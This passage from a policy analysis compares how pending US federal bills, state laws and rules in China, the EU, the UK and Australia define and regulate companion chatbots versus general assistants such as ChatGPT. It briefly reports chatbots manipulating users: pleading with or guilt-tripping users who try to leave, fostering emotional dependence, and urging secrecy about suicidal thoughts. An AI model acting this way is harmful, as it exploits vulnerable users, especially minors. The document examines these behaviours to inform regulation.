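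General law also gives careful companies little guidance. Suppose Inkwell's maker asks a lawyer whether the app may tell a 15-year-old that it cares about her. Under New York's S9051B, the lawyer can warn that the statement suggests a human emotion and is probably unlawful. Under Section 5 or negligence law, the answer depends on what the girl would believe, what the company knew, what it advertised and what happened to her afterward. A large company can afford to study these questions and defend its choices in court. A small one might remove all warm language from the app, or might do nothing and hope that no student is harmed.

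Few of the milder cases will reach a court. Suppose Inkwell's user finishes the school year slightly lonelier, with fewer friends and a habit of telling Inkwell everything. She has no medical bills and probably couldn't prove the app was responsible. A lawyer probably wouldn't take her case, and an attorney general would need records from thousands of students like her to show the app had made any difference.

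## What would Congress cover, and could federal law displace the states?

A national chatbot law could set clear duties before anyone is hurt, and members of both parties have proposed one. As of early December 2026, none of their bills appears to have become law. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Several state laws take effect on January 1. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, said she would prefer a national standard "but we can't wait," according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

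### The GUARD Act's new definition

The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Josh Hawley.

The committee also replaced the intent test that Gluck and Fryc had described in February. Under the amended text in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), it no longer matters what a company designed its chatbot to do. A chatbot is a companion if it acts "in a manner that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and does at least one of the following:

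- shows persistent affection or attachment toward the user, or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user";
- presents a lasting identity, persona or character, and holds itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

People often tell ChatGPT how they feel, and it often replies with sympathy. OpenAI could argue that a kind answer to a sad message doesn't simulate anything, and that "sustained" excludes occasional emotional conversations. But "sustained" may describe only the relationship, in which case one emotional conversation might be enough to meet the definition. ChatGPT could plausibly be a companion under this wording, and so could Inkwell, the invented homework assistant, which most likely fell outside the original definition.

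The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had warned that the original definition would "easily sweep in general-purpose tools like ChatGPT." EFF's paraphrase of the definition left out the words "is designed to," which would have been OpenAI's best defense. Since the committee has deleted those words, the warning fits the amended bill better than the original.

The amended bill requires age checks only for companions, so much depends on whether ChatGPT is one. When the act took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account and restore each one only after an age check showed that the user was an adult. If ChatGPT is a companion, that includes the accounts of people who use it only for spreadsheets. OpenAI might offer teenagers a separate version that avoids emotional conversation and argue that it is a different chatbot,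 but adults would still have to pass an age check to use the ordinary one.

Other parts of the bill would apply to ChatGPT in any case. Every consumer chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is AI, and could not claim to be human or a licensed professional. An operator could face a criminal fine of up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that induces them to harm themselves or commit violence. The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the ban, the age checks or the disclosure rules. State attorneys general could only ask a court to stop a violation, and the bill gives users no right to sue.

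### Bills that cover chatbots in general

The House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 to 117 on June 29, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Its chatbot provisions, known as SAFE Bots, are fairly mild. The bill would require parental controls for AI chatbots, and the version a House committee approved in March would have barred chatbots from posing as doctors or therapists, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. These rules are not limited to companion chatbots, so they would probably apply to ChatGPT.

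The main obstacle to the package is a dispute over social media that has little to do with chatbots. Several senators want social media companies to have a legal "duty of care" toward minors, which the House bill lacks. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the revised House version "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. It also approved a bill that would commission a study of AI toys. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the package would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to adopt new safeguards.

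The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced in April, covers any public website or app that offers a chatbot "as its primary function." ChatGPT, Character.AI and Google's stand-alone Gemini app all fit that definition. Gemini inside an email program may not, because that program's primary function is email. The bill therefore has the same main weakness as the embedded-service exemptions in state bills.

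A child under 13 could use a covered chatbot only through a family account. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the parent could choose to make it a family account. Parents with a family account could:

- limit how long the child uses the chatbot;
- turn off notifications, rewards and purchases;
- stop the chatbot from writing unless the child writes first;
- decide how long it may use what the child tells it;
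- read the full record of the child's conversations.

Each setting would start at its most protective level, though the bill doesn't say how many minutes a day that would allow. If a parent consents but doesn't create a family account, the company would have to lock most of these settings at that level. It wouldn't have to lock the memory limit, so a chatbot might remember more for a teenager without a family account than for one who has one.

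The CHATBOT Act would apply when a company knows a user's age or should know it from the circumstances. It would not require age checks. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The version approved in August would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

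The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies can keep and use what minors tell them. Its findings refer to teenagers forming "deep emotional bonds with AI chatbots" in general, so its sponsors evidently didn't see attachment as a problem only for companion apps. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill, says in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee removed the bill's private right of action.

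The committee also argued about chatbot memory. Senator Ted Cruz, its chairman, wanted to let parents choose a longer retention period, because memory makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, answered that unlimited memory is risky for children (Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

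Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, and it has gone to the Commerce Committee. Like California's Adam's Law, it would require risk assessments before release, crisis protocols and independent audits, but its audits would be annual. It would also stop chatbots from mimicking human emotions "to isolate children or foster unhealthy emotional dependence," according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Under the bill, Inkwell could still tell a student "I'm so happy you passed!", which New York's S9051B probably forbids. The bill addresses chatbot providers in general, probably including ChatGPT.

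The U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0* (2026), which Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced in July, covers a narrower category and is meant to protect minors who use companion chatbots. It would require age checks, parental controls and usage limits, and would prohibit romantic or emotionally manipulative conversations with minors, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). It would also create separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. ChatGPT is hard to place in this scheme because a teenager might use it to study chemistry, ask about a rash and talk about a breakup in the same evening.

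| Bill | Latest recorded step | Chatbots covered | Who would enforce it | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, S. 3062 | Reported to the Senate, May 11 | Companions for the ban, all chatbots for disclosures | US attorney general, with a smaller role for states | Possibly a companion |
| KIDS Act, H.R. 7757 | Passed the House, June 29 | Chatbots in general | Federal and state officials | Probably covered |
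| CHATBOT Act, S. 4407 | Approved in committee, August 5 | Services that are mainly chatbots | FTC and state attorneys general | Covered |
| Youth AI Privacy Act, S. 4199 | Approved in committee, August 5 | Chatbots in general | Public officials, after the committee removed private suits | Probably covered |
| SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855 | Sent to committee, June | Chatbots in general | Unclear | Probably covered |
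| CHAT Act 2.0 | Introduced, July | Mainly companions | FTC and state attorneys general | Uncertain |

### A ban or a set of duties

Suppose a 15-year-old has a simulated boyfriend on a romance app and uses ChatGPT for chemistry. Under a ban that used the intent test from the original GUARD Act, she would lose the romance app and keep ChatGPT. If she then asked ChatGPT to play the boyfriend, the ban would not apply unless the government could show that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT for that purpose. OpenAI would have to follow the bill's rules on disclosure and sexual content, but the bill would not stop ChatGPT from telling her it had missed her. That is a serious gap because some people form romantic attachments to ChatGPT.

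Under the amended definition, she might lose both products. That would close the gap, but she would also lose a chemistry tutor because it can respond when she is upset.

Under the CHATBOT Act, she could keep both the romance app and ChatGPT if a parent agreed, with limited time and notifications off in each. This is better for her schoolwork, but it lets a product built to simulate romance stay on her phone. It also depends heavily on her parents. Some parents will refuse, and others will approve everything without reading it. As introduced, the bill would let a parent with a family account read every conversation, with no exception for a child asking what to do about abuse at home.

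An intent-based ban makes the most sense for products whose whole purpose is unsuitable for children. It does little about a general assistant that becomes a companion through use. Duties for every chatbot can address that problem without taking the assistant away from children, but they have to be specific enough to change what it says. Parental controls and a reminder that ChatGPT is AI would not change its responses.

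### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can pass a statute that expressly overrides certain kinds of state law. Even when a federal statute does not expressly override state law, a court can set aside a state law that conflicts with it, for instance because no company could obey both.

A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose Congress required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to AI. Washington State could still enforce its rule requiring hourly reminders if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

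The GUARD Act would set a floor, because it leaves in place any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. But MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* warned that it could preempt current state laws. An operator might argue that Adam's Law is less protective than the GUARD Act because it lets minors use companions under restrictions. However, the clause protecting state laws doesn't expressly override weaker ones, and an operator that kept minors out would comply with both laws, so a court would have little reason to strike down Adam's Law.

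### The attempts to override state AI laws

Companies that operate nationally have reason to want a single rule. Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that the state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. Proposals to override state AI laws are mostly about other subjects, but a broad enough clause could override the chatbot laws too.

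President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for legislation to preempt those laws and led to the FTC's proposed statement on steering AI outputs. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. The order said the legislation should not preempt state child-safety laws. MultiState reports that the administration later asked Congress to spare state rules that protect children from harmful chatbot interactions.

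That exception would protect some companion laws better than others. New York's S9051B is almost entirely about minors, but the state's Article 47 and the crisis protocol in California's SB 243 protect users of every age. An operator could argue that the latter two are general AI rules that happen to help children. If a court agreed, adults could lose protections that lawmakers did not intend to remove.

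On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would leave in place laws on the use or deployment of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companion laws should mostly survive, because they regulate what an operator offers to the public. A law that regulates a finished product doesn't specifically regulate development, even if a company has to retrain its model to comply, as it might under New York's ban on flattery.

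Safety groups still opposed the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor under state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said state laws already "do far more for Americans on issues like child safety."

Within a week, the White House was negotiating a different deal, which would block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, protections against unauthorized digital replicas, and federal age verification, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The Kids Online Safety Act is aimed at social media, games, messaging, and video streaming. Unless the deal kept the exception for children, states could lose their chatbot rules in exchange for a law about other products.

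In contrast, a compromise in late June changed the KIDS Act's preemption clause to allow stricter state laws. Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said that states could keep passing and enforcing stronger laws. On that reading, Adam's Law and S9051B would stay in force, and ChatGPT's operator would have to follow them as well as the milder federal rules.

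In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill to make developers of the most advanced models guard against catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws, but that no text was public by September 14. Its effect on chatbot laws depends on the unpublished wording. If the bill overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk, companion chatbot laws would stay in force. If it overrode every state AI law and made no exception for children, it could override Adam's Law before that law's main duties begin in July 2027.

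## How do other countries decide which chatbots to cover?

Congress could still override the state laws, but American assistants are also subject to rules abroad. China has national rules specifically for AI that keeps up an emotional relationship with users. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia rely mostly on broader laws about AI, personal data and online content.

### China: sustained emotional interaction

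The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to give the public in China continuing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support.

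The measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if the service does not involve sustained emotional interaction. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) includes this condition, while Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) presents a simple exclusion for task-oriented AI. A service that meets the condition already falls outside the definition, so the list exempts nothing more, though it may reassure companies that make ordinary tools. The maker of Inkwell, the invented homework assistant, could not escape the measures just by calling it educational.

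Coverage therefore depends largely on the word "sustained," which was missing from the definition in the draft of December 2025. That draft, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered any product that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people, so one kind reply to a miserable student might have been enough to bring a product under the rules. Under the final wording, Inkwell is probably outside the measures if the student asks for comfort once, and may be inside if she returns for it every night. The text doesn't specify how many nights are enough, or whether a regulator should look at typical users or the most attached ones. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese law article, argue that the definitions need work and propose adding a list of covered services to the general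 description.

An operator of a covered service has to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use;
- show a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI when a user seems overly dependent;
- end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave, without trying to keep it going;
- step in when a user is clearly at risk of suicide, and contact that person's guardian or emergency contact;
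- identify minors and switch them to a special mode with options such as time limits.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules applies it to every user. The rule on leaving would prohibit the emotional pressure that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using when simulated users said goodbye.

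Operators may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other covered service. Adults get more protection than under most American companion laws. For example, operators may not cater to users so heavily that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. But users give up some privacy, because they must register their age and a guardian or emergency contact, whom the operator may later call.

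The measures cover services regardless of how many users they have. An operator must give the provincial regulator a safety assessment before it launches a covered service or adds such a feature, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The fines are low. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A large company would worry more about regulators' power to shut down its service, or about app stores, which must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

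### What China's assistants did

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are general-purpose assistants that let users build "agents." An agent could be a tutor, a role-playing character or a companion, with its own name and a fixed personality. Chen reported that in early July, ByteDance told users Doubao's agents would go offline on July 15, citing "product function adjustments." Alibaba said Qwen's human-like and user-made agents would stop on July 10 and its other agent functions on July 15. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Tencent had already removed the companion service from its assistant, Yuanbao, on June 30.

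No regulator appears to have ordered these changes, but their timing suggests that the new rules were the main reason. Alibaba's notice referred to "humanlike interactive agents," which is close to the title of the measures. An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a feature with poor commercial prospects.

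The companies kept the assistants but removed the personas, including named tutors as well as simulated boyfriends, because the shutdowns covered agents in general. This left open whether the rules cover the ordinary assistant. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), nearly 4,000 times the threshold for a safety assessment. Some of those users surely confide in it without a persona.

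The change was abrupt for people who had grown attached to their agents. One 24-year-old student had sometimes spent more than five hours a day talking to a Doubao agent based on a video game character. Another woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with an agent modeled on her former boyfriend. She tried moving it to Maoxiang, a sister app that ByteDance directed users to, then paid to rebuild it on another platform. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that companies should let users save their memories and move their characters.

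Operators of other chatbots reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks. The rules seem to have moved some attached users from general assistants to other products, but it is unknown whether those users became any less dependent.

### The European Union: manipulation and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for companion chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Many of the act's other duties depend on what a company intends its system to be used for, but this ban can apply even if the company didn't intend to distort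 behavior. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers both assistants and companion apps, but a violation is hard to prove for either. If Inkwell told a lonely student "I'll always be here," a regulator would have to show that the sentence was manipulative, changed what she did and was likely to lead to significant harm. The regulator would have a stronger case against a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay, but a few extra messages are not significant harm, so it would need evidence of what happens to people over months.

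One example of potentially significant harm in the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on the bans is a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make people attached and encourages addiction-like behavior. An assistant that did the same could break the same rule.

The act's disclosure duty is easier to apply. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that, from August 2, 2026, operators of companions and other chatbots had to disclose that their products are not human. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, as it may often be with ChatGPT.

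The European Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law, to address manipulative and addictive design in consumer products. It could cover practices that fall below the AI Act's threshold for harm, such as a chatbot making users feel guilty about leaving.

### The United Kingdom: how the content reaches the user

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly regulates search engines and user-to-user services, where people see what others post. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that a chatbot is covered if it works as a search engine, produces pornography or operates on a social media service. Most other chatbot output falls outside the act.

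The act can therefore cover one part of an assistant but not another. Inkwell is probably covered when it searches the web for photographs of the Dust Bowl, but not when it comforts a student. A character platform where people share the personas they build probably counts as user-to-user, while a private conversation with a similar persona on ChatGPT probably doesn't.

This gap became a political problem in early 2026, when people used xAI's assistant, Grok, to create sexualized fake images of women and children. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, investigated the social network X, which offers Grok to its users. In February, it decided not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app, according to CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow. An assistant may therefore be covered in the UK only because it is part of a social network, while being a feature of another product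 may exempt it in Colorado.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised that month to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties," DW reported. In March, the government proposed changes to two bills before Parliament, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. One amendment let a minister extend the act to chatbots by regulation.

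Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she also said that a child entrapped by a chatbot has "nowhere to turn," because the regulator does not have to handle individual complaints and the police have no perpetrator to pursue. On March 18, the Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reported that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

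The Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content. The power does not affect assistants until a minister uses it to make regulations, which may be hard to write. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons said chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate a law he already considers too prescriptive.

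If the regulations follow the government's stated plan, they will cover both ChatGPT and Replika. Operators would have to guard against their chatbots encouraging someone to commit suicide, which is a crime in the UK. But the regulations will have little effect on relational behavior, such as a chatbot telling a lonely child that it missed her, because that is not a crime.

### Australia: what a chatbot could produce

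Australia regulates chatbots through its Age-Restricted Material Codes, which aim to keep children away from pornography, high-impact violence and material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), published by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, confirms that the codes apply to text-based companion chatbots as well as images and video. The codes that matter most for chatbots took effect on March 9, 2026.

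Industry associations wrote the codes, including one that represents Google, Meta and Microsoft. Australian law openly gives industry this job, while American critics complain that technology companies draft chatbot laws in private. The Australian law also lets the eSafety Commissioner reject a weak draft and impose her own standard. In April 2025 she told the associations that their drafts fell short. She was also concerned that the measures on companion features did not cover companions inside messaging and social media services. Her position is nearly the opposite of an embedded-service exemption. She registered the last six codes in September 2025, after the associations revised them.

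A companion chatbot that can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to it, according to the regulator's announcement on Medianet. An operator can instead stop the chatbot from producing it. It must also provide crisis and mental health information, according to eSafety.

Australia's rules cover more than companion chatbots. Its age checks apply to generative AI systems, "including companion chatbots," according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). Under eSafety's *Codes and Standards* (2025), the regulator's guidance for companies, many ordinary websites and business services start in the lowest of three risk tiers. A "high impact" generative AI service has to assess its own risk or accept the highest tier. The lowest tier also includes "general purpose"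 services, a term that does not refer to general-purpose AI assistants here.

Inkwell's operator would therefore have to find out whether students can get the assistant to write a sex scene or describe methods of self-harm. If they can, the operator must prevent this or check users' ages. A company that adds a companion feature must separately assess the risk that the chatbot will generate harmful content, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care*. But the codes are about restricted material, so Inkwell's operator would run little risk of breaking them if the assistant said "I love talking to you" but never produced anything explicit or dangerous.

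Australia's penalties are far larger than China's. A court can fine a company up to five times the maximum of 30,000 penalty units for an individual, and each unit was worth A$330 in December 2025:

30,000 × A$330 × 5 = A$49.5 million

The regulator usually tries milder measures first. It can make an informal request or issue a formal warning, and under the codes it can direct a company to comply before it seeks a penalty for disobeying. It also accepts complaints from the public about breaches, which answers part of Baroness Kidron's objection to the British system.

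### Product, practice or risk

| | What brings a chatbot in | Main duties | What this means for Inkwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Human-like, sustained emotional interaction | Reminders, crisis contacts, a mode for minors and no virtual partners for them | Covered if students rely on it for comfort over time |
| European Union | Talking directly to people, for disclosure; harmful manipulation, for the ban | Disclose that it is AI; do not manipulate | Disclosure unless obvious; ordinary warmth is probably lawful |
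| United Kingdom | Search, pornography or user-to-user features; possibly all chatbots later | Deal with illegal content and content harmful to children | Partly covered now |
| Australia | Risk of producing age-restricted material | Prevent the material or check ages; offer crisis information | Covered if students can get such material from it |

None of the four systems depends on whether a company markets its chatbot as a friend. China comes closest to regulating a product, because it bans virtual partners and relatives for minors, but its general definition describes a practice. The European Union also regulates practices, but its ban requires evidence of harm, which China's definition does not. Australia regulates by risk, much as a capability test would, although the relevant capability is producing explicit or dangerous material rather than forming a bond. The UK fits none of these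 descriptions well, because coverage there depends on the kind of service and how content reaches the user.

Of the four, only China's measures directly restrict much relational behavior. This makes it harder to define which chatbots they cover, because a regulator can test an assistant for explicit material more easily than it can decide when the assistant's comforting of a user has become sustained.

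### Whom regulators have pursued

Regulators have taken early action against general-purpose assistants, but mostly over issues other than attachment. The closest comparison between an assistant and a companion app comes from Italy. Its data protection authority blocked Replika in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and in 2025 fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for violating general data protection law. Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy notice, and no effective age check even though it claimed to exclude minors.

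The same authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because ChatGPT had no age checks either. The authority did not need to decide whether either product was a companion. OpenAI contested the fine in court, so it shows how the regulator interpreted the law but not necessarily what judges will uphold.

In early 2026, European and British regulators both opened investigations involving Grok over sexualized images. PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* noted that the European investigation covered X as well as Grok.

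Australia's regulator, eSafety, has concentrated on companion apps. In October 2025 it sent four companies legal notices demanding information about how they protected children. Its March 2026 report reviewed Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and found that most relied on users to state their own age, according to CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. The report did not review any general-purpose assistants. eSafety has committed in its guidance to focus on the most serious harms and risks, so the codes can cover an assistant for years without the regulator contacting its provider.

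## What are the arguments for and against covering general assistants?

Supporters of broad coverage talk mostly about what assistants tell children and how many children use them, while opponents talk mostly about what everyone else would lose under the rules. Free speech is a separate objection because a court can strike down a rule even if it is good policy.

### The same words in a different product

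The most direct argument for coverage is that a lonely teenager reacts to what a chatbot tells her, regardless of how the app store labels the chatbot, and general-purpose assistants sometimes produce the same sentences as companion apps. A rule meant to prevent the harm should therefore apply to both. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting New York's S9051, makes this case, stating that general-purpose chatbots "can produce the same types of harm" as AI companions.

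New York's attorney general, Letitia James, helped develop the bill and doesn't limit her concern to companion apps either. She says in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that too many children encounter dangerous content "while using chatbots." In December 2025, she and 41 other attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025).

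An assistant can also become more like a companion after its release. Less than a day after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get more human-like personalities and, for verified adults, erotica. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan criticized the timing in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

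One reply is that the risk also depends on the rest of the product. "I missed you" may mean more from a character that the user has named, dressed and paid for than from an assistant that just fixed a spreadsheet. This is probably true on average, but some people become attached to plain ChatGPT. A rule on specific features could also restrict the harmful words in every chatbot without putting assistants under companion laws.

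### Relabeling products and moving users

A narrow category gives companies a reason to relabel their products. If coverage depends on how a company describes or designs its product, and compliance is expensive, some companies will change the description without changing the product. Critics of the embedded-service exemption made a similar argument, that it would have let a company escape a law by putting its chatbot inside another app.

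A company could try to avoid the companion rules by relabeling its app as a general assistant, but an app that stops advertising a virtual girlfriend loses the customers who search for one. Companies would be more tempted to relabel products that only partly resemble companions, such as a tutoring app that has a name and a face and regularly asks about the student's day.

Supporters of coverage can also argue that strict rules for companion apps alone could push users who are attached to their chatbots toward products with fewer safeguards. These users want the bond more than any particular app, and an assistant may provide it if they ask. There is some evidence from China that users do switch. When ByteDance and Alibaba removed personas from their assistants, other chatbot operators reported an influx of users.

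Whether the move hurts them depends on which assistant they switch to. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, the two Claude models rarely encouraged a bond, even under pressure. A teenager who leaves an app that pleads with her to stay might be better off with an assistant like that, even if it is unregulated.

### Where the children are

Common Sense Media also argues that a law for minors should cover general-purpose assistants because more minors use them than use companions. It says a student who starts with homework and later turns to personal topics is more likely to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend, but the fact sheet gives no figures for how often this happens. When New York's legislature passed the bill in June, Common Sense Media (2026) warned that a homework helper could quickly become "a sexualized relationship or even a suicide coach."

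OpenAI told California legislators that its data show most teenagers use the technology for specific projects (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Even if that is true, a small share of a very large group could still be in danger.

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 teenage users, an assistant has 3 million, and 5,000 teenagers on each are dangerously attached. The assistant endangers as many teenagers as the companion app, so there is no reason to ignore it. But a rule that applies to every teenage user affects 20 people for each endangered teenager on the companion app and 600 on the assistant. A crisis referral would barely affect the other 599, but a two-hour daily limit would take away time with the assistant that many of them need for schoolwork.

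### What a student would lose

Memory, encouragement and sympathy help simulate friendship, but they also help people learn, so rules written to prevent simulated friendship will make ordinary assistants worse. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, advises legislators to write clear definitions with carveouts and not to restrict content, set time limits or "scapegoat sycophancy." The Business Council of New York State argued that S9051 would deprive minors of educational opportunities. Even Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York conference, who supports the bill, said chatbots can be "powerful learning supports" when no teacher or parent is available.

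How much a student would lose under these rules depends on which function they restrict. She can do without flattery, because Inkwell, the invented homework assistant, can tell her what works in her essay without gushing. Memory is harder to replace, and limiting it may protect students less than legislators expect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier chats had little effect on most measures of attachment.

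Emotional support is the hardest case. The National Alliance on Mental Illness in New York, which backed S9051, said that some AI tools "can help when used responsibly, but others can cause harm." A law can allow an assistant to comfort a miserable student but forbid it from encouraging dependence. California's Adam's Law attempts this, though an operator will have trouble telling when comfort begins to encourage dependence.

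### Age checks, costs and attention

Many adults use general-purpose assistants, so applying rules for minors to these assistants may require many adults to prove their age. ITIF opposes age checks for all users, and the Chamber of Progress objected to Hawaii's bill on similar grounds.

Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would mark a device as a child's during setup or later, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. Adults would not have to do anything. California's age signal also comes from the device, but it puts every user in an age bracket. The flag is better for adults' privacy, but a child whose parents never turn it on would be treated as an adult, and those parents may be the ones who supervise her least. Common Sense Media prefers age assurance with strong privacy protections.

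Part of this objection no longer applies if a duty covers users of every age. For example, a rule against chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving needs no age check, and few adults would object to it.

Opponents also argue that broad rules favor large companies. Testing, audits and legal advice cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and the large one can spread the expense over far more users. The Business Council warned of "unquantifiable litigation risk," though it was criticizing an earlier draft that allowed private lawsuits. But a narrow category may favor large companies even more, because it places the costs on small companion apps and spares OpenAI and Google. Adam's Law addresses the problem more directly by delaying audits for smaller companies.

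The last practical objection is that regulators have limited staff, so a regulator that has to watch every tutor and writing tool may do less about the worst apps. Simulated romance is probably riskier per user than homework help. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, observes that S9051B puts a chatbot that urges secrecy about suicidal thoughts under the same prohibition as a tutor that praises homework.

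A regulator can still choose which products to focus on under a broad law. Australia's age checks apply to generative AI in general, but its regulator has so far concentrated on companion apps.

### Some duties for every chatbot

Legislators can apply some companion-chatbot duties to assistants without applying all of them. The GUARD Act would require all consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but would ban minors only from companion chatbots. Ambrose wants policymakers to address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, but opposes most broader restrictions.

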